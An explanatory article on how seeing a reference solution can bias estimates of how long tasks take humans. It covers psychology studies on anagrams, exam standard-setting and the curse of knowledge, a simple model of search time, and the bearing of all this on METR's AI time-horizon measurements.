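# How seeing the solution biases estimates of how long a task takes

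## What is a task-time estimate, and what does a solution leave out?

A task-time estimate is a judgement of how long a person would need to complete a particular piece of work. People make such estimates to plan projects. AI researchers also use them when they describe what an AI model can do by how long the tasks it completes would take a human. For some of those tasks, nobody has reliably timed a human at work, so researchers rely on an estimate instead. The estimator may already have seen the solution, which doesn't show how long someone spent looking for it, so the estimate could be too low.

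In an invented example, a web shop sometimes charges a customer twice. An engineer who is new to the code starts on the bug report at nine in the morning. She suspects the payment provider, reads its logs for an hour and finds nothing wrong. She then spends most of another hour trying and failing to reproduce the double charge on her own machine. Her machine runs on universal time, and the bug appears only where local time differs from it. At noon she sees that the retry code compares a local time with a universal one, so for some customers the program treats a payment made a minute ago as one that expired hours ago, and sends it again. The fix is one line, which takes five minutes to type and test.

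Those five minutes are the *execution time*, the time needed to carry out a known solution. The three hours before them are the *search time*, the time spent finding the solution, including the diagnosis and the wrong approaches. The line she merges into the code is the *reference solution*, a known correct answer to the task. Anyone who reads it can see roughly what the execution involved, but not the hour spent on the payment logs.

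One way to find out how long this bug takes to fix is to hire another engineer, withhold the fix and time the work. A timed attempt by someone who has not seen the solution is a *baseline*. Asking someone to estimate the time is cheaper. A judge who sees only the bug report produces a *blind estimate*, and a judge who has also seen the merged line produces a *solution-informed estimate*. The *underestimation ratio* is the measured time divided by the estimated time, so it is above 1 when the estimate was too low. A judge who counted only execution would estimate five minutes for this bug. The measured time was 185 minutes, so the ratio would be 37. Most people would presumably allow some time for the search, but the question is how much.

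### The bias, stated exactly

Suppose that judges who see the fix put the bug at 20 minutes on average, and that judges who see only the report put it at 90. (These numbers are invented too.) The solution-informed estimate is too low by a factor of 9.25, and it is tempting to blame all of that on the solution. But the blind judges were also too low, by a factor of about 2, and they had seen nothing. The whole gap splits into two parts:

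measured / informed = (measured / blind) × (blind / informed)

185 / 20 = (185 / 90) × (90 / 20), or 9.25 ≈ 2.06 × 4.5

Only the last factor, 4.5, is the bias. It is the ratio between the informed and blind estimates of the same task, or the difference between their logarithms. The factor of 2.06 has other causes, such as general optimism, a vague bug report or an engineer having a bad day. A study that compares solution-informed estimates with actual times, without blind estimates, measures only the product of these factors and cannot separate them.

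One of those other causes is the time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 50 baselines for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure of AI ability described below. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, this took between a quarter and three quarters of people's time. It isn't really search or execution, and a judge thinking about the problem itself can forget to count it, whether or not they have seen the solution.

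By this definition, an estimate can be exactly right and still be biased. If the bug report sounds alarming and blind judges say six hours, while informed judges say 185 minutes, then seeing the solution has nearly halved the estimate and made it more accurate. This can happen because a solution carries real information, such as how short the fix is. "Bias" here means a shift in judgement that comes from seeing the answer, and whether the shift does harm depends on how the blind estimates compared with the actual time.

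### Whose time?

The judge must also imagine a particular person doing the task, and for software the choice of person can affect the estimate more than anything else. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long the repository's maintainers and outside contractors needed to resolve them. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could merge it. Across the four issues with both timings, a tiny sample, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long.

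Most of this difference seems to be time spent on search. Kwa and colleagues describe how a maintainer can guess at a bug's cause from past bugs in the same package and knows the code well enough to find where the fix belongs. The contractors lacked this knowledge and also had to look up tools and techniques that the maintainers used every day. Even an issue that asked only for simple comments in ten files, which sounds like pure execution, took a contractor 93 minutes and a maintainer 5.

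A low estimate can come from the bias or from imagining someone who knows the code well. Suppose the maintainer of the web shop would have recognised the double charge at once and fixed it in 20 minutes. A judge who answers "20 minutes" may have forgotten the search because the fix was on the screen, or may have correctly estimated the maintainer's time. In either case, a newcomer's baseline of 185 minutes is 9.25 times the estimate. Distinguishing the two explanations requires estimates for the same imagined person from judges who have not seen the fix, and it helps if the instructions specify that person. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, asked its annotators to imagine an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code.

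METR defines a task's length by how long it would take a newcomer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, a two-hour task is roughly one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. METR adds that its task times are probably longer than a professional who already has the context would need for the same work.

### Why anyone estimates

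Timing people is better than estimating how long they would take, but it is expensive. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), a paper on dividing work among AI models of different sizes, shows what careful timing involves. At least three computer science graduates worked on each task independently. Each read the task once in full, started a stopwatch, solved the task without help from a language model and handed in both the time and the answer. Their times agreed well. For the hardest category of coding puzzle, however, the researchers used published estimates because of the cost of timing people.

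The cost of timing people on a task grows with the task's length. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that timing people on a set of 110 office tasks of about three hours each would cost $4,950, with one person per task at $15 an hour. The paper ran no controlled baseline and took rough times from the edit history of the documents that served as model answers. Skilled engineers cost far more. Kwa and colleagues use a rate of $143.61 an hour, derived from a Google engineer's salary, to compare the cost of AI runs with human labour. At that rate, a single eight-hour attempt costs about $1,150, and a single attempt at a one-month task (167 working hours) costs about $24,000.

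Attempts can also fail. In the original METR study, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and on the longest ones the success rate was often below half. Some people lacked the expertise. Others gave up for reasons that had little to do with the task. The payment scheme rewarded success and speed, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by quitting and moving on. METR computes a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are. A baseline is still a better measure than an estimate, but where it is too low, the underestimation ratio is too low as well.

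A METR researcher, replying to comments under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining and still wished it had baselines for every task. In the original study, researchers estimated the times for 21 of the 169 tasks. Baselines are scarcest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January 2026, the tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with a human baseline fell from six to five. Baselines for long tasks are still needed, since METR's November 2026 update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

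### Why show the judge the answer?

Anyone who builds a benchmark has to check, before using a task, that its description contains what a solver needs and that the automatic scoring will accept a correct answer. Both are hard to check without a correct answer to run against the tests. In the web shop example, a checker would want to know whether the tests accept the one-line fix and whether they also accept another correct fix, such as storing every time in universal time from the start.

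The other reason to show the solution is speed. A checker who sees the fix can understand in ten minutes a bug that took the engineer a morning, and giving a time estimate adds perhaps one minute. A judge who hasn't seen the fix must start diagnosing the bug to do better than guess, which is part of the work that estimates are meant to avoid. Showing the solution is therefore sensible, but it can bias estimates even when everyone is careful.

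Not every task-time estimate is informed by a solution, though. Kwa and colleagues based their estimates partly on quality-assurance runs, which are attempts at the task under looser conditions than a baseline, and partly on the times of similar tasks that had baselines. Neither method requires seeing the solution. METR's measurements page also mentions estimates by human experts, who may or may not have seen the solution.

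Some pressures also push estimates upward. Nobody completed a baseline of the task behind the contributor's post, so METR based its figure mainly on the hours his own playtester reported. He and the playtester were both paid more if that number was higher. He says they were both honest but still distrusts the result, especially because METR's data list the easy version of his task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

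### The time horizon

These task times feed into a single number for each AI model. The *time horizon* is the human task time at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR has the model attempt each task several times, scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits this formula:

success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, taken from baselines where they exist and estimated otherwise, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β, which also differs from model to model, sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The fitting procedure adjusts *h* and β to match the model's successes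 and failures, and takes *t* as given.

With natural logarithms, the formula means that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*) raised to the power β. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has odds of 3 to 1 on a 20-minute task, a 75% chance of success. On a 185-minute task, its chance is about 24%. These are the two candidate lengths of the double-charge bug, so the choice between them determines whether a failure on that bug is surprising. If the fit uses 20 minutes, the failure lowers the model's estimated horizon, even though the bug was really a three-hour job. Whether such errors also change the trend from one model to the next depends on whether they grow with the length of the task.

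ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that the original analysis treats each human time as precisely known, even where no human succeeded and the time is a rough estimate. The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found the line nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

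The *doubling time* is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. Researchers calculate it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025, and METR got 131 days for models since 2023 on its enlarged set of tasks.

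## Does knowing the answer make a problem look easier for others?

Psychologists have come closest to testing this with anagrams. Nearly all the time spent on an anagram goes into finding the word, since writing it down takes almost none. In 1996, Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby published a method that involved showing people some of the solutions beforehand and then asking how hard others would find each anagram. Nussinson and Koriat (2008), in *Correcting experience-based judgments*, extended the method in an experiment with 48 American students at the University of Haifa.

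Each student first read 44 five-letter words for two seconds each, then tried to solve 88 anagrams, half of which had solutions from that list. Anyone who hadn't found the word after 20 seconds heard the answer. After each anagram, the student marked on a line how hard other students would find it, and the researchers converted the mark to a number from 1 (very easy) to 255 (very hard).

Students typically solved an anagram in 2.5 seconds if they had read its solution on a word list beforehand, and in 4.3 seconds if they hadn't. Half the students didn't know that the words and the anagrams were connected. These students rated the anagrams whose solutions they had read as easier for other people too, at 95 on average, against 112 for the others. The anagrams themselves can't explain this difference, because the researchers rotated which ones had their solutions on the list. General optimism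 can't explain it either, since an optimist would underrate the difficulty of both kinds.

The effect exists, at least for anagrams, but it is modest, at 17 points on a 254-point line. Every student knew the answer by the time they gave a rating, and the difference was whether they'd had to find the word unaided. The result therefore doesn't quite compare judges who knew the answer with judges who didn't.

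### Does a warning help?

Nussinson and Koriat warned the other half of the students that some solutions had appeared on the word list, that this would make those anagrams easier to solve, and that they should try not to let it affect their ratings. After each anagram, these students also said whether they thought its solution had been on the list. Their average rating was nearly the same for anagrams whose solutions they thought had been on the list (114) and for the others (118). Nussinson and Koriat conclude that people can correct for the bias when they know about it and recognise the items it affects.

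The correction looks weaker if one sorts the anagrams by whether the students had actually read the solutions. The students recognised 71% of the solutions they had seen and wrongly "recognised" 22% of those they hadn't. So about a quarter of the anagrams they called old were new, and about a quarter of those they called new were old, which by itself would narrow the gap between the two groups of ratings. Sorted by actual exposure, the published averages imply a gap of about 12 points for the warned students, compared with 17 for the unwarned ones. Even that improvement could be due to chance, since a difference this large would turn up about 16% of the time if the warning did nothing. Kelley and Jacoby had found a correction by actual exposure. Nussinson and Koriat suggest that their own students may have had less attention to spare because each round also included a second task.

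The warned students also rated everything as harder. By the same calculation, they gave about 123 to the anagrams whose solutions they had never read, while the unwarned students gave 112. The warning therefore worked partly by raising ratings in general, which would make an average estimate look better without fixing the estimates that were wrong.

In the second task, both groups still showed the bias. The students saw the anagram they had just rated next to another of matched difficulty and had to choose quickly which one other people would find harder. Both groups chose the anagram they had rated about 47% of the time when they hadn't seen its solution beforehand, and about 40% when they had (or, in the warned group, when they thought they had). The warned students had adjusted their considered ratings, but under time pressure they chose much as the unwarned students did.

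Earlier research summarised by Nussinson and Koriat suggests that people correct for a distorted experience only if they are aware of what is distorting it, believe that this makes the experience a poor guide, and have enough motivation, time and attention. An engineer who estimates a task's length after reading the fix knows that they have read it, but whether they see this as a distortion, or have time to do anything about it, will depend on how the estimating is organised. Warnings have a mixed record elsewhere too. In 1996, Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell reported that explicitly warning people about the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what others know, did not reduce it.

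### Why would a known answer mislead?

Nussinson and Koriat propose that people mistake the ease of their own thinking for the ease of the problem. When the solution comes to mind quickly, the anagram feels easy, and the person treats that feeling as evidence about the anagram. The feeling arises automatically, through a process people aren't aware of, so they can correct only how they use it. The ratings fit this account. Among the unwarned students, the correlation between how long they took to solve an anagram and how hard they rated it was 0.67, out of a maximum of 1. The warned students relied somewhat less on their own solving time, with a correlation of 0.57.

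How long a problem takes you is usually a reasonable guide to how long it will take other people, but you lose that guide once you have learned the answer. In four experiments reported in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), people studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their predictions worse. Tullis and Feder attribute this to the loss of useful cues rather than to people relying too heavily on their own knowledge. For example, someone who has never heard of a river can guess that few others have, but after studying they know all the rivers and can no longer tell which are obscure.

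These two explanations predict different mistakes, though both could be true. If ease of thinking is the problem, reading the fix should make tasks look shorter. If the problem is a lost cue, the judge becomes worse at telling long tasks from short ones, and individual estimates could be too high or too low.

Knowing the answer could also make it hard to imagine the wrong paths that other people would take. *Insight Problem Solving* (Batchelder and Alexander, 2012) includes a puzzle that shows how this might happen. Two trains start 100 miles apart and travel towards each other at 50 miles an hour. A fly leaves one of them at 100 miles an hour and shuttles between them until they crash. How far does it fly? The trains meet after an hour, so the fly covers 100 miles. It's natural to start by adding up the fly's shorter and shorter trips instead, which is tedious. Once you know the short solution,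 it's hard to imagine anyone bothering with the long sum.

Batchelder and Alexander write that people who are shown the solution to an insight problem typically grasp it quickly and are often surprised by how simple it is. Batchelder has watched more than 2,000 students work on such puzzles, but this is a classroom observation, and he and Alexander did not ask the students to estimate anyone else's solving time. The two also say very little is known about how people solve these problems. The idea that judges forget the wrong paths fits the everyday experience of reading a bug fix, but it has weaker experimental support than the other two explanations.

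### Exam judges with and without the answers

Medical schools, like benchmark builders, must decide whether to show the answers to the experts who judge how hard their exam questions are. In the Angoff method, a common way to set a pass mark, each judge estimates what share of barely competent candidates would get each question right. The average over all questions and judges becomes the pass mark. A higher estimate means the judge thinks the question is easier.

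Judges rate questions as easier when they can answer them themselves. In *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees or of Judges?*, Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues had 13 trainee psychiatrists answer 120 exam questions without an answer key and estimate what percentage of minimally competent students would get each one right. The average estimate was about 55% for questions the judge answered correctly and about 9 points lower for those the judge got wrong. Some of this difference probably comes from the questions, since one that stumps a trainee psychiatrist is likely to be hard for students too. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern with 45 questions. In *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff‐Style Standard Setting Judgments*, Margolis, Mee and colleagues (2016) allowed for how difficult a question seemed and how strict each judge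 was, and answering correctly still made a difference.

This could mean that knowing the answer makes questions look too easy, or that not knowing it makes them look too hard. *The Effect of Rating Unfamiliar Items on Angoff Passing Scores* supports the second reading, because judges tended to overestimate the difficulty of questions with unfamiliar content. If so, estimates made without seeing the answer may be the less accurate ones.

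Verheggen and colleagues predicted that judges given the answer key would reason backwards from any answer they wouldn't have known, and so underestimate the question's difficulty. The panel might then agree more closely, but its estimates would be "consistently off the mark". The study didn't test this, as none of its judges had the key.

Studies that did vary access to the answers haven't confirmed the prediction. Margolis and colleagues (2016) gave judges the correct answers in the second of their two studies and found no effect on the judges' estimates. Bourque, Skinner and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method for the spring 2019 Royal College*, studied 49 raters and 203 multiple-choice questions from a Canadian medical exam. The raters used the Ebel method, judging each question's importance as well as its difficulty. Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022),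 in *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions (VSAQs) relative to Single Best Answer Questions (SBAQs)*, report that the answers made no difference in that study either.

Sam and colleagues came closest to a randomised test of showing people the solution. They trained 23 teachers at a London medical school in the Angoff method and randomly assigned 12 to see the correct answers, with a justification for each, and 11 to see only the questions. Each teacher rated the same 50 clinical cases twice, at least six weeks apart. In one version, candidates would choose from five options, and in the other they would write an answer of one to five words. The table gives the median pass mark in each condition.

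| | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who saw the answers | 60.65% | 49.95% |
| Judges who did not | 60.90% | 63.70% |

Seeing the answers did not change how difficult multiple-choice questions looked, but it made short-answer questions look harder by almost 14 points, the opposite of what Verheggen and colleagues had predicted.

The short-answer result needs some caution. The groups were small, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the answers had no effect. Sam and colleagues call this significant, but it narrowly misses the 1.25% threshold they had set to account for running several tests.

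Judges who saw the answers also seemed better at recognising how much harder the short-answer format is. Medical students who took both versions scored 21 points lower on average with short answers. A typical judge with the answers set the short-answer pass mark 14 points below their own multiple-choice mark, while a typical judge without them set it about 2 points higher. Sam and colleagues suggest that the list of acceptable answers helped judges see how difficult the questions were. The justifications may have helped too, by showing how much reasoning a question needed, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

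A software fix could have the same effect. A bug report that says "some customers pay twice" might sound like an afternoon's work. The judge then reads the fix and sees that it deals with time zones. Most experienced engineers have spent a whole day on a time zone bug, and a judge who remembers this may raise the estimate.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence against the bias than they look. Judges without the answer key still see the correct answer among the five options, and as experts they can often pick it out, so giving them the key adds little. The short-answer questions are a better comparison for software, because a bug report doesn't come with a list of candidate fixes, but many judges would have known those answers already.

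Judgements of exam questions may also be too noisy to reveal a small effect of seeing the answer key. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, note that experts have considerable difficulty judging questions accurately unless they can see how real candidates did. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a paper on exams for British physicians, cites studies suggesting that such judgements are close to random without this data.

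Showing judges real results doesn't always fix the problem. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, found that judges who had answered a question correctly tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty, even when the data contradicted it. The paper on British exams cites the opposite worry, that judges may simply copy the data.

### Predicting how long beginners take

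Unlike the anagram and exam studies, Pamela Hinds's 1999 paper *The curse of expertise* tested predictions of time. People with different amounts of experience predicted how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn simple tasks on one, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the experts underestimated the time, and those with more expertise underestimated it by more.

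This may be weaker support for the bias than it looks, because the experts had practice as well as knowing exactly which buttons to press. The beginners in the experiment got detailed instructions, but following instructions on an unfamiliar phone is slow even when there is nothing left to work out. The experts may have forgotten what it is like to be clumsy with a device, and so underestimated execution time as well as search time. The comparison between software maintainers and outside contractors has the same problem. A newcomer who has been shown the fix still lacks a maintainer's experience, so the result for experts may not apply to newcomers.

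In a better-known demonstration, Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out popular songs with their fingers and predict how often listeners would name the tune. The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge* reports that the tappers predicted 50%, but listeners named only three of 120 melodies, or 2.5%. The usual explanation is that the tappers couldn't help hearing the tune in their heads. But these figures include no predictions from people who didn't know the song, and they might also have guessed too high. Knowing the tune therefore raised predictions by at most a factor of 20, assuming that people who didn't know it would not have guessed too low.

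Newton's study followed a 1989 paper on the curse of knowledge by the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, is closely related. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth examined how people remembered the probabilities they had given to future events. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) treats hindsight bias as part of the curse of knowledge. The equivalent for task times would be an engineer who reads the fix and feels that they would have suspected the clocks from the start.

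Researchers disagree about how general this failing is. The review *I Know, You Know* argues that trouble setting aside privileged information is a general feature of human thinking, which researchers studying children and researchers studying adult judgement discovered separately. In the children's version, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and someone moves it to a box while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box. Adults can answer correctly and might still feel a pull towards what they know themselves, but O’Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, found no sign of this pull in three experiments with young adults. However, knowing where the chocolate is differs greatly from knowing how a bug works, so we can infer little from this about the size of the effect on time estimates.

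### The planning fallacy as a rival explanation

People underestimate how long tasks take even when nobody has shown them a solution. This tendency, called the *planning fallacy*, persists even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross made the standard case for it in 1994. One explanation is that people think about their plan for the current task and neglect their memories of how long similar tasks took.

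The planning fallacy could explain why task-time estimates are too low, even if seeing the solution had no effect. It could also explain some of the underestimation in Hinds's experiment, although it doesn't by itself explain why people with more expertise underestimated more. It can't explain the anagram result, where the same students rated equally hard puzzles differently depending on which solutions they had read.

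The two explanations also need different remedies. Researchers have tried to correct time predictions by asking people to think about possible surprises, break a task into its parts or recall how long earlier tasks took. Those remedies could be just as useful to a judge who has seen only the bug report. Hiding the solution would not reduce the planning fallacy.

The planning fallacy usually concerns a person's own work, but someone who estimates task times for a benchmark is judging a stranger's work. Because they have no deadline to be hopeful about and no plan to be attached to, the fallacy might be weaker for them than for people planning their own week, but this is a guess.

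### From anagrams to a day's work

The anagram experiment shows that an easy solution can make a problem look easier for other people, but there are good reasons not to apply its numbers to professional tasks. Solving an anagram takes a short, simple mental search. Mendelsohn's *An hypothesis approach to the solution of anagrams* describes this search as a series of guesses about the letter order, and five different letters have only 120 possible orders. An engineer fixing a bug has no short list of possible answers and may need to read logs, build a test or ask a colleague. Each failed attempt may take an hour instead of a second.

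The judge's experience also differs. The students in Haifa tried to solve each anagram, and the word came to them unusually fast. Someone who reads a finished fix may never try to solve the problem, so they have no misleading solving time of their own. They could still mistake a fix that is easy to read for one that is easy to find, but the anagram experiment didn't test this. The lost-cue explanation seems to apply more easily to this case, because a judge who never struggled with the problem can't use that struggle to estimate how long it takes to solve.

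Professionals can draw on experience. An engineer who has seen many other bugs knows that a one-line fix can take a morning, and might estimate the web-shop fix from similar bugs instead of starting with the few minutes of typing and adding a bit. The warned students in Haifa seem to have started with their own solving time and added a bit. They reported relying less on that time than the other students did, but no more on how common the word was or how scrambled the letters were. A small addition may be enough for an anagram, but when a task includes three hours of search, the judge has to know roughly how much to add.

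Seventeen points on a line from "very easy" to "very hard" also can't be converted into minutes, and neither can a change in the share of candidates expected to answer an exam question. After seeing the fix, someone might call a bug "a bit easier" but cut their estimate from four hours to one, or call it much easier but cut only ten minutes.

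## Why might the bias grow with difficulty, and when would it shrink?

A judge who has seen the solution needs to add time for finding it, and how much depends on why the task is hard. Some tasks take long because there is a lot to carry out, which is visible in the solution, and others because the solution is hard to find, which is not. The simple model below uses invented numbers to make this difference exact, and evidence from real developers follows it.

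### A model of search

Suppose an engineer tries one approach after another until one works. Each approach has the same probability *p* of being right, whatever happened before. A failed try costs her *c* minutes, and the right one takes *e* minutes, which is the execution time. If *p* is 1/10, she needs ten tries on average, and the first nine fail. In general she fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times, so

expected time = *e* + *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

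An estimator who ignores the search will report only *e*, the time the right approach takes. Suppose that is 20 minutes and each failed try takes 15. If each try has a 1/2 chance of success (*p* = 1/2), the solver fails once on average and needs 35 minutes, so the underestimation ratio is 1.75. If *p* is 1/10, the solver fails nine times on average and needs 155 minutes, so the ratio is 7.75. The estimate is 20 minutes in both cases because the right approach takes equally long to carry out.

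Not all of this ratio need be bias, since blind judges might underestimate the search too.

Most estimators probably add some time for the search. Someone who adds a flat 15 minutes estimates 35 minutes for both tasks, which is exactly right for the easy one but too low by a factor of 4.4 for the hard one. The ratio of actual to estimated time is still 4.4 times as high for the hard task as for the easy one, just as it was when the estimator ignored the search. If someone instead adds half of the search time, the ratios are about 1.3 for the easy task and 1.8 for the hard one, and the ratio stays below 2 however long the search is. The warned students in Haifa, who rated all the anagrams as harder, behaved more like the estimator who adds a flat amount.

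A constant *p* is the least realistic part of the model. An engineer with ten equally likely ideas who crosses off each failure expects 4.5 failures instead of nine, which brings the hard task down to about 88 minutes. Failures also teach people things that make the next try more likely to work. *Measuring Program Comprehension*, by Xia, Bao and colleagues, describes a developer who searched the web for how to connect Java to a database. The results didn't answer his question, but they contained an abbreviation he didn't know, JDBC. He added it to his query, failed again, refined the query once more and found the answer.

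The model can also be too optimistic. Batchelder and Alexander note that the natural way to start on an insight problem often rules out the solution, so *p* is zero until the solver looks at the problem differently. One of their puzzles removes two opposite corners from an eight-by-eight board and asks whether dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. You can try layouts for hours without finding out. Colouring the board like a chessboard shows at once that they can't, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour.

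### When the feedback comes late

Search time also depends on how soon the engineer learns that a choice was wrong. Suppose a fix requires four choices, each with three options, only one of which is right. If she gets feedback after every choice, she can settle them one at a time. The right option is equally likely to be the first, second or third she tries, so she expects one failure per choice, or four altogether.

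If she gets feedback only at the end, she has to get all four choices right together. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths, and if she tries them in random order without repeats, she will fail 40 times on average. At 15 minutes per failure, the search takes ten hours, compared with one hour when feedback comes early. If execution takes 20 minutes, the ratio of total time to execution time is 31 with late feedback and 4 with early feedback. The 31 is probably too low, since each failed try now involves four choices. The finished fix contains the same four choices either way, so a judge may not be able to tell from it when she got feedback.

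Making a task longer doesn't necessarily raise the ratio. Suppose a task has eight choices and takes 40 minutes to execute. With feedback after each choice, the engineer expects eight failures and 160 minutes in total, so the ratio is still 4. With feedback only at the end, she expects 3,280 failures, or 820 hours of searching.

Engineers create their own feedback when they search for a bug. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) asked 11 professional engineers and one researcher to debug 27 real bugs in the open-source programs find and grep. Some participants changed the failing test until it passed, then compared the two runs. Others stepped through the program from the start, checking at each point whether things still looked right.

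One of the crashes in grep came from a simple mistake in an operator. The mistake corrupted the program's memory, but the program crashed far from the mistake, and participants found the crash very difficult to diagnose. Its average debugging time in *DBGBench*, the dataset from the same experiment, is 65 minutes.

A judge who sees one solution may also overlook the others, which would push the estimate up. If two of the 81 paths work, the expected number of failures drops from 40 to about 26. Böhme and colleagues found that 18 of the 27 bugs had at least one correct fix that differed in concept from the developer's. The extra fixes probably saved less time than the example implies, because they mostly became available only after the engineer had found the cause, and on average 10 of the 12 participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug.

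### When the forgotten time is fixed

Judges can forget set-up time as well as search time. A person may need to read instructions, install tools or find their way around the code before starting. If this takes *s* minutes and the estimator leaves it out, the ratio is 1 + *s*/*e*, which falls as tasks get longer. With half an hour of forgotten set-up, a 10-minute task takes four times the estimate, an hour-long task takes 1.5 times, and an eight-hour task takes about 1.06 times.

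An estimator who forgot all the time that Kwa and colleagues saw people spend on instructions and submission would underestimate tasks of 5 to 15 minutes by a factor of 1.3 to 4. Blind judges can forget this time too, so if the ratio falls for this reason, we learn little about the effect of seeing the solution.

Set-up can take days on a large project. Xia and colleagues recorded the computer activity of professional developers for two weeks. One developer, whom they excluded from their results, had recently joined his project and worked 96 hours in that time to become familiar with it, compared with a median of 37.4 hours for the whole group. Set-up that long would still matter for a task lasting a week. Set-up time may also grow with the task, since a bigger task usually involves more of the code.

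The instructions to estimators can also create such a gap. SWE-bench Verified asked its annotators to treat the first few hours of getting to know the code as already spent, so their estimates exclude those hours, while a newcomer's measured time includes them.

### Which average?

Two equally skilled people can take very different times on the same task because one happens to try the right approach first. In the model with *p* = 1/10, one engineer in ten finishes in 20 minutes, and about one in five needs more than four hours. Nobody can finish faster than the execution time, but there is no limit on how long a search can last. This skews search times, and a few very long searches pull up the mean.

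Half the engineers finish this task within 110 minutes, but the mean is 155. An estimator who says 110 is right about the typical time, but the estimate would look too low by a factor of 1.4 when compared with the mean.

METR's geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, which gives less weight to very long attempts. It also covers only successes, so it leaves out the long searches that people abandon. The table shows the effect in the model if everyone gives up after four hours, with the ratio to the 20-minute estimate in brackets.

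| Average | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 35 minutes (1.75) | 155 minutes (7.75) |
| Geometric mean | 31 minutes (1.5) | 105 minutes (5.2) |
| Geometric mean of attempts that succeed within four hours | 31 minutes (1.5) | 76 minutes (3.8) |

The estimates are equally bad in every row, but the ratio grows by a factor of 4.4 from the easy task to the hard one using the mean, and by only about 2.5 using the geometric mean of the successes. A study that uses the geometric mean of people's successful times could therefore miss much of the growth.

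Böhme and colleagues' experiment can't show how skewed real search times are, because it didn't capture the full length of the longest searches. They asked participants to spend about 45 minutes on each bug, and the longest option on the questionnaire was "60 minutes or more".

### How developers spend their time

The model matters only if search takes up a large part of real work. Xia and colleagues collected the largest set of logged activity, covering 3,148 working hours by 78 developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies. Their software recorded mouse and keyboard activity in programming tools, web browsers and document editors. Developers spent 57.6% of their time on comprehension, such as reading code or documentation, 24.0% on navigation, such as looking for the right file, and 5.0% on editing.

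Some of the time developers spend outside editing is execution rather than search. The software counted pauses of between one second and five minutes as comprehension, even when a developer already knew the fix and had only stopped to think about the next line. Even someone who has seen the fix must read the surrounding code to apply it safely. The logs also cover all kinds of project work, including new features. Earlier, smaller studies cited by Xia and colleagues estimated that comprehension takes from 35% to 70% of developers' time.

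Other findings from the logs fit the idea that people search less when they know more. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones. Developers on projects that had already been released spent a larger share of their time on it than those on projects still in development.

Böhme and colleagues asked participants how long they had spent diagnosing and patching bugs. The averages were 32 minutes for diagnosis and 16 for patching. If patching were all execution, an estimator who counted only execution would guess 16 minutes for a 48-minute task, and the ratio of actual to estimated time would be 3. Patching also involves some search, so the ratio might be higher. These times are self-reported, and some participants said they found it hard to separate the two activities. The pattern agrees with a questionnaire by Hirsch and Hofer (2021), in which 102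 programmers described bugs they had recently fixed and finding a bug was harder than reproducing or fixing it.

How much searching a task takes also depends on who does it. In a pilot for their experiment, Böhme and colleagues gave the same bugs to five graduate students who considered themselves advanced or expert C programmers. In seven hours, the students submitted five patches between them. One professional in the main study fixed all 27 bugs in 21.5 hours, or about 48 minutes each. Nobody had shown the students the fixes, but they said afterwards that they had underestimated the effort and overestimated their own skill.

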